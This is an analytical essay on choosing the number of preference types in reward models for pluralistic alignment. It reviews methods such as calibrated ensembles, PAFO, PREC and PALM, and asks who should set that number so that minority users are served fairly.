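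Someone who makes this objection could answer that the developer should use the largest K the data support and let the combining rule merge types if necessary. This is often sensible, since two types are easy to merge later but impossible to separate without going back to the original choices. However, it also answers the question in premise 3, because it accepts more invented types to avoid merging real groups. Whether that is wise depends on the combining rule, since an invented type can do much more harm under the worst-off rule than under a population average.

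The objection is right when the developer has enough data to learn the finer types accurately and the rule for combining the types' preferences gives the same result for every defensible K. A population average of approval rates meets the second condition exactly. Rules that protect small groups generally don't, so developers who adopt such a rule for ethical reasons have the most reason to treat the choice of K as ethical too.

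### Doing without types

The problem may be dividing people into types at all. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that chatbots should adapt to individuals. On this view, people with unusual preferences would get much better answers and nobody else would get worse ones. If each person can have their own reward function, there seems to be no K to choose.

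#### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid sorting people into groups altogether. They train several reward functions, called an ensemble, to reproduce how people divide on each comparison. If 70% of annotators prefer one response, then reward functions with 70% of the total weight should rank it higher. Write p* for the true share of annotators who prefer the first of two responses, and p̂ for the total weight of the reward functions that do. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

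$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^{*})^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where the average is over prompts and pairs of responses. Training needs the percentages but not the identities of the annotators. It adds one reward function at a time, each fitted to the error that the previous ones left.

In tests on four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward functions matched the percentages better than any single function that always picks a winner could. The researchers trained ensembles of up to eight, and the improvement tended to level off at around six. They also proved that an ensemble whose size is proportional to 1/ε is always enough, where ε is the error allowed, so the number of reward functions depends on how much error the developer tolerates.

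A developer's tolerance for error can exclude a small group. Suppose 8% of people disagree with an otherwise unanimous population on some comparison. An ensemble that does not represent them predicts 100% agreement when the true figure is 92%, so its squared error is 0.08², or 0.0064. If they disagree on one comparison in seven, the average error across all comparisons is only about 0.0009. A developer who tolerates an error of 0.001 could therefore leave the group out completely. Leaving out a group of 22% in the same way would produce more than seven times as much error, because the error grows with the square of the group's size.

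Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, which are reward functions that disagree with people much more often than the best single function does. They aim to exclude extreme views that most annotators would strongly reject. But this measures how unusual a view is, not how harmful it is. If the 80 are the only dissenters, a reward function that matches their preferences disagrees with a random annotator 11.5 times as often as the majority's does. A developer who set the limit at 11 times could remove the 80's function from a perfectly calibrated ensemble, and the theorem would still guarantee an error of no more than 0.01.

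The researchers give "normative considerations" as one reason for keeping the ensemble small, alongside cost and accuracy. They worry that extreme personalisation could create echo chambers and increase polarisation. This reasonable concern makes the size of the ensemble partly a value judgment, by their own account.

#### Personalised reward models

Other systems learn a reward model that takes each user's history into account. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, used simulated users to test how well such systems serve people with unusual preferences. In the first dataset, Personal-LLM, 100 users had different tastes, and the minority was the 15% whose choices agreed least with the others'. In the second, DSP, 500 users each preferred one of five styles. Three styles had 5% of the users each and formed the minority, and the other two had 25% and 60%. Every user supplied 20 training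 examples.

The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly by a single reward model, by three existing personalised methods (VPL, GPO and P-RLHF) and by PAFO, the researchers' own method.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| VPL | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
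| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Two of the three existing methods did little or nothing for the minority, and on Personal-LLM they did worse than the single model. P-RLHF helped a lot, but a gap remained. Twenty examples are too few to learn a person's preferences from scratch, so a personalised model also has to learn from other users, most of whom belong to the majority.

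PAFO narrows the gap by bringing groups back during training. It trains a model on everyone, fine-tunes specialist models on minority data, and then trains one model to imitate whichever specialist suits each user. The finished model needs no group labels, but someone has to decide who counts as a minority before training starts. Zhao and colleagues tried cut-offs of 10%, 15% and 20%, and PAFO beat P-RLHF at all three, which suggests that the exact boundary may not matter much. A specialist trained for the minority was still more accurate for those users than PAFO, at 86.7% and 82.7% on the two datasets, but it was much worse for the majority.

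#### Dimensions and pooling

Many personalised models describe each person by a position in a space with a limited number of dimensions, and the developer chooses that number. Suppose that groups B and C differ from the majority, group A, to the same degree but in unrelated ways. A model with two dimensions can represent all three groups. If the model has only one, the dimension that captures the most variation runs almost directly from A to B, because B has more members than C. The model then places C close to A and treats C's members much like A's.

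Developers also choose how strongly to pool people's data. A simple model estimates a person's preference as a weighted average of that person's own choices and everyone's:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{m}{m+c}\,(\text{own rate}) + \frac{c}{m+c}\,(\text{population rate})$$

Here m is the number of choices the person has made and c is the pooling strength. Suppose someone picks the shorter answer 90% of the time in 20 comparisons, while the population picks it 30% of the time. With c=20 the estimate is 60%, so the model correctly predicts that this person prefers short answers. With c=60 the estimate is 45%, so it wrongly predicts that they prefer long ones. A developer can estimate c from the data, but usually does so by choosing the value that works best on average, which gives most of the influence to people with common preferences.

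The individual-model objection is still right that the choice matters less as people supply more data. After 1,000 comparisons, the same person's estimate is about 87% even with c=60. Individual models also have no sudden cut-off at which a group loses its reward function. For someone who uses a chatbot every day and lets it learn from the conversations, an individual model may leave little for the developer to decide. For new users, and for anyone whose history the company does not keep, the developer still makes much the same choice by setting the ensemble size, dimension and pooling strength. A company that needs one policy for everybody also still needs a combining rule.

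### Why K differs from a learning rate

If choosing K involves a value judgment, perhaps choosing any setting in a reward model does. The argument would then seem too broad, because it would also turn the choice of learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the model at each step, into an ethical question.

Harvard and Winsberg would accept part of this conclusion, since they think scientists' choices of categories, datasets and parameter values all depend on purposes. But some choices matter much more than others. Douglas holds that scientists need not consider social values when there is almost no chance of error, or when an error would affect nothing outside the research. Errors in research on the coherence of atom beams, for example, seem unlikely to affect anyone else.

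Researchers could test whether a setting meets these conditions by training the system several times with each value that competent engineers would all accept. They would then record how accurately each version predicts every person's choices and how well its answers suit that person. The setting involves a value judgment if changing it within this range reliably helps some people at the expense of others. Repeating the training separates real effects from chance, and tracking individuals avoids the need to list groups in advance.

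A learning rate will usually fail this test. If it is much too high, training fails for everyone, so there is no conflict of interest. Among rates that work well, who gains and who loses should mostly vary from run to run. If the same people kept losing, choosing the learning rate would also involve a value judgment, even though it is a technical setting.

The PAFO experiments include one setting that trades the majority's accuracy for the minority's and one that does not. The weight that controls how closely the final model imitates the specialists had a large effect on accuracy for the minority and almost none for the majority, so it could be chosen to suit the minority without a sacrifice from anyone else. A simpler method gave the minority's examples extra weight in training. Compared with P-RLHF on DSP, it raised accuracy for the minority from 69.7% to 72.7% but lowered it for the majority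 from 78.4% to 76.4%. Deciding how much extra weight to give is therefore a value judgment in a way that choosing the imitation weight is not.

Changing K may or may not create a conflict between groups. If each type gets equal weight, moving from K=2 to K=3 changes the chatbot's answer from s to t, which helps the C group at the expense of the other two. With accurate routing, however, the same move gives the B group a response it likes better and leaves everyone else's unchanged. In that case, K=3 is the better choice if the company can afford the third model and learn it well, and the extra type creates no privacy risk.

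## Who chooses K now and who should

The choice of K can help some people while hurting others, so it matters who makes it. In most research so far, the people who build the model choose K. At least one team wants to let the deployer choose, meaning the company that puts the finished system into use.

### PREC and the deployer

Kim and colleagues designed their robotics system, PREC, for machines such as powered exoskeletons, which help people walk. American rules for medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, so a company could hardly afford to develop a separate controller for every customer. Kim and colleagues therefore let the deployer choose K.

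The researchers tested PREC with 30 simulated users and four simulated robots. A script gave each user weights for three qualities of movement, such as stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait, and the user labelled a movement good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each user labelled 50 movements for two of the robots and 100 for the other two. PREC then learned two, three or five reward functions and trained one controller for each.

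The researchers measured how well the controllers suited the users by the average score, the average among the worst-off 30%, and Nash welfare, a geometric mean that drops sharply if anyone's score is near zero. When the labels were accurate, K=3 and K=5 outperformed a single shared controller, a separate controller for each user and three other methods on all three measures for every robot. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

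On one robot, separate controllers had the highest average and Nash welfare once each user supplied 500 labels. The single shared controller was best or nearly best for the worst-off users when labels were scarce, but it did much worse for them with 500 labels than with 100.

The silhouette would have been a poor guide to K here. In a related test of how well PREC grouped the users, the average silhouette was 0.64 at K=2, 0.61 at K=3 and 0.54 at K=5, but K=3 and K=5 improved welfare most consistently.

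Reporting three welfare measures for several values of K is good practice, but even the measure for the worst-off can barely change when a small group's scores do. In the population of 1,000, the worst-off 30% would be 300 people. If a third type raised the scores of the 80 people with preference C by 0.2, the average for those 300 would rise by only about 0.05.

Kim and colleagues used scripts as users and leave tests with real people to future work. They also did not derive K from any regulation. Strict testing rules make each type more expensive, but a deployer still has to decide how much to spend on serving a small group better.

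Chen and colleagues dislike leaving such decisions to designers. They built PAL partly in response to methods in which "the system designer decides the number and axes" that matter, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. PAL learns the axes from people's choices instead. It represents person i's tastes by an ideal point, and predicts that the person will prefer whichever response is closer to it:

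$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k$$

Here each p is a learned prototype, and each person's weights w are non-negative and add up to one. The number of prototypes, K, is still a setting. With K=2, everyone's ideal point lies on the line between the two prototypes, even if some people's tastes are far from it. PAL therefore addresses the complaint about axes but not the one about number.

### What chatbot developers publish

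No major chatbot developer appears to publish its K, the sizes of its preference types, or which people its reward model fits badly. Outsiders do not know whether these companies' reward models distinguish types at all. If a company uses standard RLHF, its K is 1, whether or not anyone there thought of it as a choice.

The companies do publish how they want their models to behave. OpenAI introduced the latest version of its rules in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the rules and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for its model and thank outside reviewers.

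*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, objects that this constitution leaves Anthropic to decide. It also argues that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when they should stay open to public debate. This worry is fair, but people can at least read the constitution and argue with it, which they can't do with an unpublished K. A description of the behaviour a company wants also doesn't show whose preferences its reward model learned.

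### Public-input exercises

AI companies have consulted the public several times since 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person read five to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same responses by OpenAI's existing rules, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. That average could hide a small group whose rankings matched much less often. For example, it would still be about 80% if the match were 45% for 8% of people and 83% for everyone else.

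OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The researchers focused on preferences that the participants had in common, and did not check the final proposals with them. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults, but this exercise updated only one. The participants influenced its contents, but the published account doesn't mention asking them whether there should be more than one set.

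In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria for judging the responses, which the same participants had written or rated. The full version has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and many of them conflict. A shorter version keeps at most four per prompt, chosen for high average ratings and compatibility. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version has one criterion to avoid religious commentary and another to include the Islamic context, and the shorter version has neither.

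The limit of four has much the same effect as a small K, and Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects dominant perspectives. Both versions predicted a crowd's combined ranking of new responses about equally well, matching it on 75% and 76% of pairs. But a combined ranking gives a small group little weight, so this test could easily miss what such a group lost. Releasing the full version was valuable because other researchers can use it to look for groups that the short one leaves out.

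A forum in November 2025 came closer to the question of K. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced it as a joint project with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the 503 participants, from the United States and India, preferred AI agents tailored to their culture over standardised ones. They also wanted to supply the relevant information themselves rather than have an agent infer it from their location or language. This is some evidence against K=1 and against assigning people to types without asking them. But culture is only one way of dividing people, and Meta's summary does not mention the number of groups or how small a group could be.

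In the earlier exercise by Huang and colleagues, participants voted on rules for a chatbot, but the Polis software determined the number of opinion groups. None of these published accounts describes asking participants to choose the number of types or the minimum size of a type.

There may soon be more opportunities to ask the public. In *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, describes its plan to turn its Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations, into permanent infrastructure in 2026. Meta, Cohere and Taiwan's digital ministry have already used the results. Members of such a panel could say how often a chatbot should be allowed to misjudge what someone wants, and for how many people in a hundred it should be allowed to exceed that rate, though it would make little sense to ask them whether K should be 3 or 5.

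### Five candidates for the decision

A good decision-maker would understand the data, have no stake in the answer, be accountable to the people affected and be able to revise the choice. Each of the five obvious candidates is weak on at least one of these points.

The modeller, who fits the reward model, knows the most about the data. Only someone who has inspected the fitted types can say which values of K are plausible and whom each one fits badly. Modellers already make similar decisions, such as how to handle disagreement among raters. When Ali and colleagues trained language models on people's ratings of toxicity, keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's. Modellers can also easily refit a model before its release. Their main weakness is accountability, because the people affected did not choose the modellers and usually do not know who they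 are. Modellers may also favour a K that makes their own method look good.

The deployer knows what each extra type costs to test and run, and can change K in the next release. It is also the obvious party to hold responsible if the system harms someone. Its main weakness is a conflict of interest, because it pays for each extra type while other people bear most of the harm of merging types. Suppose 80,000 of a company's million users have preference C, and each brings in $100 a year. If merging them with another group made a tenth of them leave, the company would lose $800,000 a year. If a separate model for them cost $1 million a year, merging would be more profitable, even though the 72,000 who stayed would get worse answers.

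Public trust in AI companies is also low. Anthropic (2026) reported a survey of 51,993 Americans in which 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The survey had no question about preference types, but low trust gives companies a reason to let outsiders check their choice of K.

A regulator or standards body has no product to sell and can apply the same rule to every company. Voters have some control over a regulator through the legislature, though less over a private standards body. But a regulator would struggle to know the right K for each company, because it depends on the users and the data. Requiring K=5 everywhere would force some companies to invent types and others to merge real ones. Rules also take a long time to change, and a government may not want to recognise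 some groups. Regulators are therefore better placed to set a minimum standard of service, or to decide what companies must disclose, than to choose K.

The people whose preferences are modelled have the strongest claim to a say in choosing K, since they live with the result. They also know how much a bad answer matters to them, which the comparisons do not record. But a simple vote would repeat the problem preference types are meant to solve. If a third type has a small downside for everyone and helps only the 80 people with preference C, the other 920 can vote it down. A random panel of 500 would include about 40 people with preference C, but those 40 might not know they had anything in common.

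Users who choose a model at run time have the fewest conflicts of interest and can change their minds immediately. Participants in the forum Meta reported also preferred giving direct input. But users can choose only among the models a company has built. If B's tastes determine the model that B and C share, a menu of that model and A's offers the 80 nothing better. Many people will also never change the default, and OpenAI itself calls defaults powerful.

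All five can still be useful if they make different parts of the decision. For example, the public could say what each person is entitled to from the system, while the modeller works out how many types that requires.

### Computing K from a guarantee

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, provide the mathematics for this division of labour. They define a (λ, ν)-portfolio as a set of models in which at least a share ν of people have some model whose error for them is no greater than λ. If e is the error of model k for person i, the set must satisfy

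$$\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\big\{\, i : \min_{1 \le k \le K} e_{ik} \le \lambda \,\big\}\Big| \;\ge\; \nu$$

where the vertical bars count the people who meet the condition. Someone chooses λ and ν, and an algorithm looks for the smallest K that satisfies them. A simple greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the model that covers the most people who are still uncovered. It can return more models than necessary, but for a fixed list of candidate models, a slower method called integer programming finds the smallest set.

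Suppose that in the population of 1,000, each group's reward function mispredicts 10% of its own members' choices and 21% of each other group's. If these three reward functions are the candidates, the guarantee determines K as follows.

| Largest acceptable error (λ) | Share to cover (ν) | Smallest K | People not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 1 | Nobody |
| 15% | 70% | 1 | B and C (300 people) |
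| 15% | 90% | 2 | C (80 people) |
| 15% | 95% | 3 | Nobody |
| 5% | Any | None | Everybody |

This lets people debate the first two columns without knowing any statistics. In the last row, no number of types is enough, so the modeller would have to report that the public had asked for something the data can't support. Choosing ν still involves a value judgment, because the system can leave out everyone with preference C if ν is 90% but not if it is 95%. Some members of any group larger than 1 − ν must be covered, so ν works rather like an electoral threshold.

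#### The Arena votes

Moondra and colleagues tried the method on data from Arena, a website where anonymous users compare answers from two language models. The data contained 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, in 116 languages. The researchers fitted one global Bradley-Terry ranking and 388 others for particular languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner a probability of at least 1 − λ. Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same λ.

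This comparison does not show that there are five types of voter. The researchers treated every vote as a separate user, and a single vote is easy to cover. If everyone voted by tossing a coin, a ranking with wide gaps between the models would confidently predict half the votes correctly by luck. Five unrelated rankings of this kind would miss a vote only if all five were wrong, so they would cover 31 votes out of 32, or about 97%. Two exactly opposite rankings would cover every vote. The global ranking scores badly largely because its gaps are small, so it makes few confident predictions.

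A better test would judge each ranking on many choices by the same person. If a ranking had to predict at least 16 of someone's 20 choices, five unrelated rankings would cover only about 3% of people who chose at random. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that without voters' identities they cannot tell differences between people apart from one person's inconsistency. Their evidence that language matters is stronger, because rankings for particular languages separated the models much more clearly than rankings fitted to random groups of votes.

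The list of candidate models also limits whom a portfolio can cover. The researchers set a minimum group size of 50 votes and left out any smaller group. They also defined the groups by language and task, so people who share an unusual taste but not a language would have no ranking fitted specifically to them.

Portfolios are useful for finding the people a system fails. In a second experiment, Moondra and colleagues used COMPAS, an American dataset about criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend within two years. With λ at 0.4, their portfolio covered about 84% of the defendants. Those left out were mostly under 45 with few earlier offences, and all of them had reoffended. A developer could describe uncovered users in the same way, which would reveal more about a reward model's failures than its average accuracy does.

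### PALM's guarantee for every weighting

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, offer a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many people hold a preference. Their algorithm, PALM, starts with a fixed list of reward functions, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. It represents a preference as a set of weights w that are non-negative and add up to one. Let J be how well a model π does under those weights, including any penalty for drifting from the original model, and let opt be the best achievable result. PALM returns a set of models such that, for every possible w, at least one model satisfies

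$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{opt}_w - \delta$$

The developer chooses tolerances that limit ε and δ, and the number of models follows from them. Tighter tolerances generally require more models.

Training a model for every set of weights would take far too much compute, so PALM first lays a grid over the possible weights. It then trains a model only where it can't prove that an existing one is good enough, and removes any redundant models at the end. With three reward functions, it trained 14 models for a grid of 61 points and kept six. In an experiment with four reward functions, it trained 11 or 12 models for a grid of 14,911 points and kept five. Across four tasks, its portfolios usually came closer to the best achievable results than portfolios of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weights.

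PALM gives the same guarantee to a set of weights that only one person holds as to one that 700 people share. It therefore has no minimum group size, which is an advantage over a (λ, ν)-portfolio for the 80 people with preference C.

However, the guarantee covers only preferences that someone can express by weighting the listed reward functions. If the 80 care about a quality that is not on the list, the guarantee doesn't protect them. The weights can't be negative, so a person who hates jokes can give humour a weight of zero but can't ask for less of it. The designer therefore still controls the axes, which Chen and colleagues complained about. The experiments used randomly sampled or evenly spaced weights, not the preferences of real people.

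PALM could also make it easier for users to choose for themselves. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25 may not get the behaviour they expected. A menu of a few models with sample answers would be easier to use, but the models on it need to differ. In one example, two of three evenly spaced weightings produced almost identical answers, while PALM's three answers were all distinct.

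### Other ways to limit discretion

#### Fixing the size floor in advance

A developer who has seen the types can choose a minimum group size that produces the result it wants. If the 80 people have expensive or embarrassing preferences, a 10% minimum removes them while looking like a neutral rule. Announcing the minimum before fitting the model prevents this, as long as the developer also collects enough data to detect groups of that size.

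By the earlier size-floor formula, a developer with 1,000 annotators needs about 44 comparisons per person to recognise a typical distinct group of 5%, and about 90 for a group of 2%, if BIC's sample size is the number of annotators. A developer who promised to recognise groups of 2% but collected only 20 comparisons per annotator would probably fail to do so.

Announcing a floor does not settle how high it should be. The developer also has to say whether the floor is a percentage of annotators or of users, and how different from everyone else a group must be to count as distinct.

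#### Reporting results for every plausible K

The tests of PREC already report welfare for three values of K. A company could publish the same figures, along with the size of each type and the model's accuracy for the 5% of people it fits worst. It should also say how many people would get noticeably different answers at the next value of K. Outsiders could then see whether a company that chose K=2 had saved money by serving a particular group less well.

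Publication does not determine which K is used, and a company can ignore every complaint. The smallest types may also need less detailed descriptions to protect their members' privacy.

#### Letting people contest their type

A developer that assigns users to types could show them a plain description of their type and let them switch or answer "none of these". Switching corrects a wrong assignment when a suitable type exists. If none does, a record of who answered "none of these" could help the developer find a missing one. If those users' choices resemble one another, that is good evidence for raising K.

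Using complaints to decide when to add a type relies on people noticing that the answers suit them badly, and many won't bother to complain. Someone also has to decide how many complaints justify a new type, which sets another minimum group size. If a chatbot is trained on an average over types, its users have no individual assignment to contest, so they would need a way to challenge the types themselves.

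#### Scheduled review

Courts expect legislatures to revisit electoral thresholds, and governments revise census categories. Developers could reconsider K at fixed intervals, and whenever the amount of data doubles or the product enters a new country. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its rules as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts. A company could add K to a similar process with little extra work.

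Setting a date for a review leaves open what evidence would justify changing K. Refitting the model can also move people between types even if K stays the same, so some users would see their chatbot change for no apparent reason. A review should therefore check how many people changed type, as well as whether the new model predicts better.

### Who sets λ and ν

The public is the best source for λ and ν, because these values set how badly a system may serve someone and how many people it may serve worse than that. But most people can expect to be among those the system covers. If ν is 90%, the 920 people in groups A and B lose nothing when the system leaves out the other 80. A panel would answer more fairly if its members were asked before they knew their types, although people with unusual tastes often know they have them.

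A regulator could therefore set a minimum ν for high-stakes uses and let public panels ask for more. The modeller would compute K and report who remains uncovered, and the deployer would have to explain publicly why it released fewer types than the guarantee required, if it did so. Users could still override their own assignment. This would give the company less freedom to favour cheap answers without requiring the public or the regulator to understand mixture models. It would be excessive for a setting that affects only the length of answers, where a published K and an easy way to switch are probably enough.

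Even with λ and ν fixed, whoever chooses the test prompts can change K. The 21% error in the example assumes that the groups disagree on one comparison in seven. If the developer added enough uncontroversial prompts to reduce that rate to one in 20, a single reward function would mispredict only 14% of the choices of the people it fits worst. With λ at 15%, K=1 would then cover all 1,000 people, although nobody's preferences had changed. A public guarantee therefore has to specify the prompts too, and it may need separate values of λ for subjects such as medical advice.
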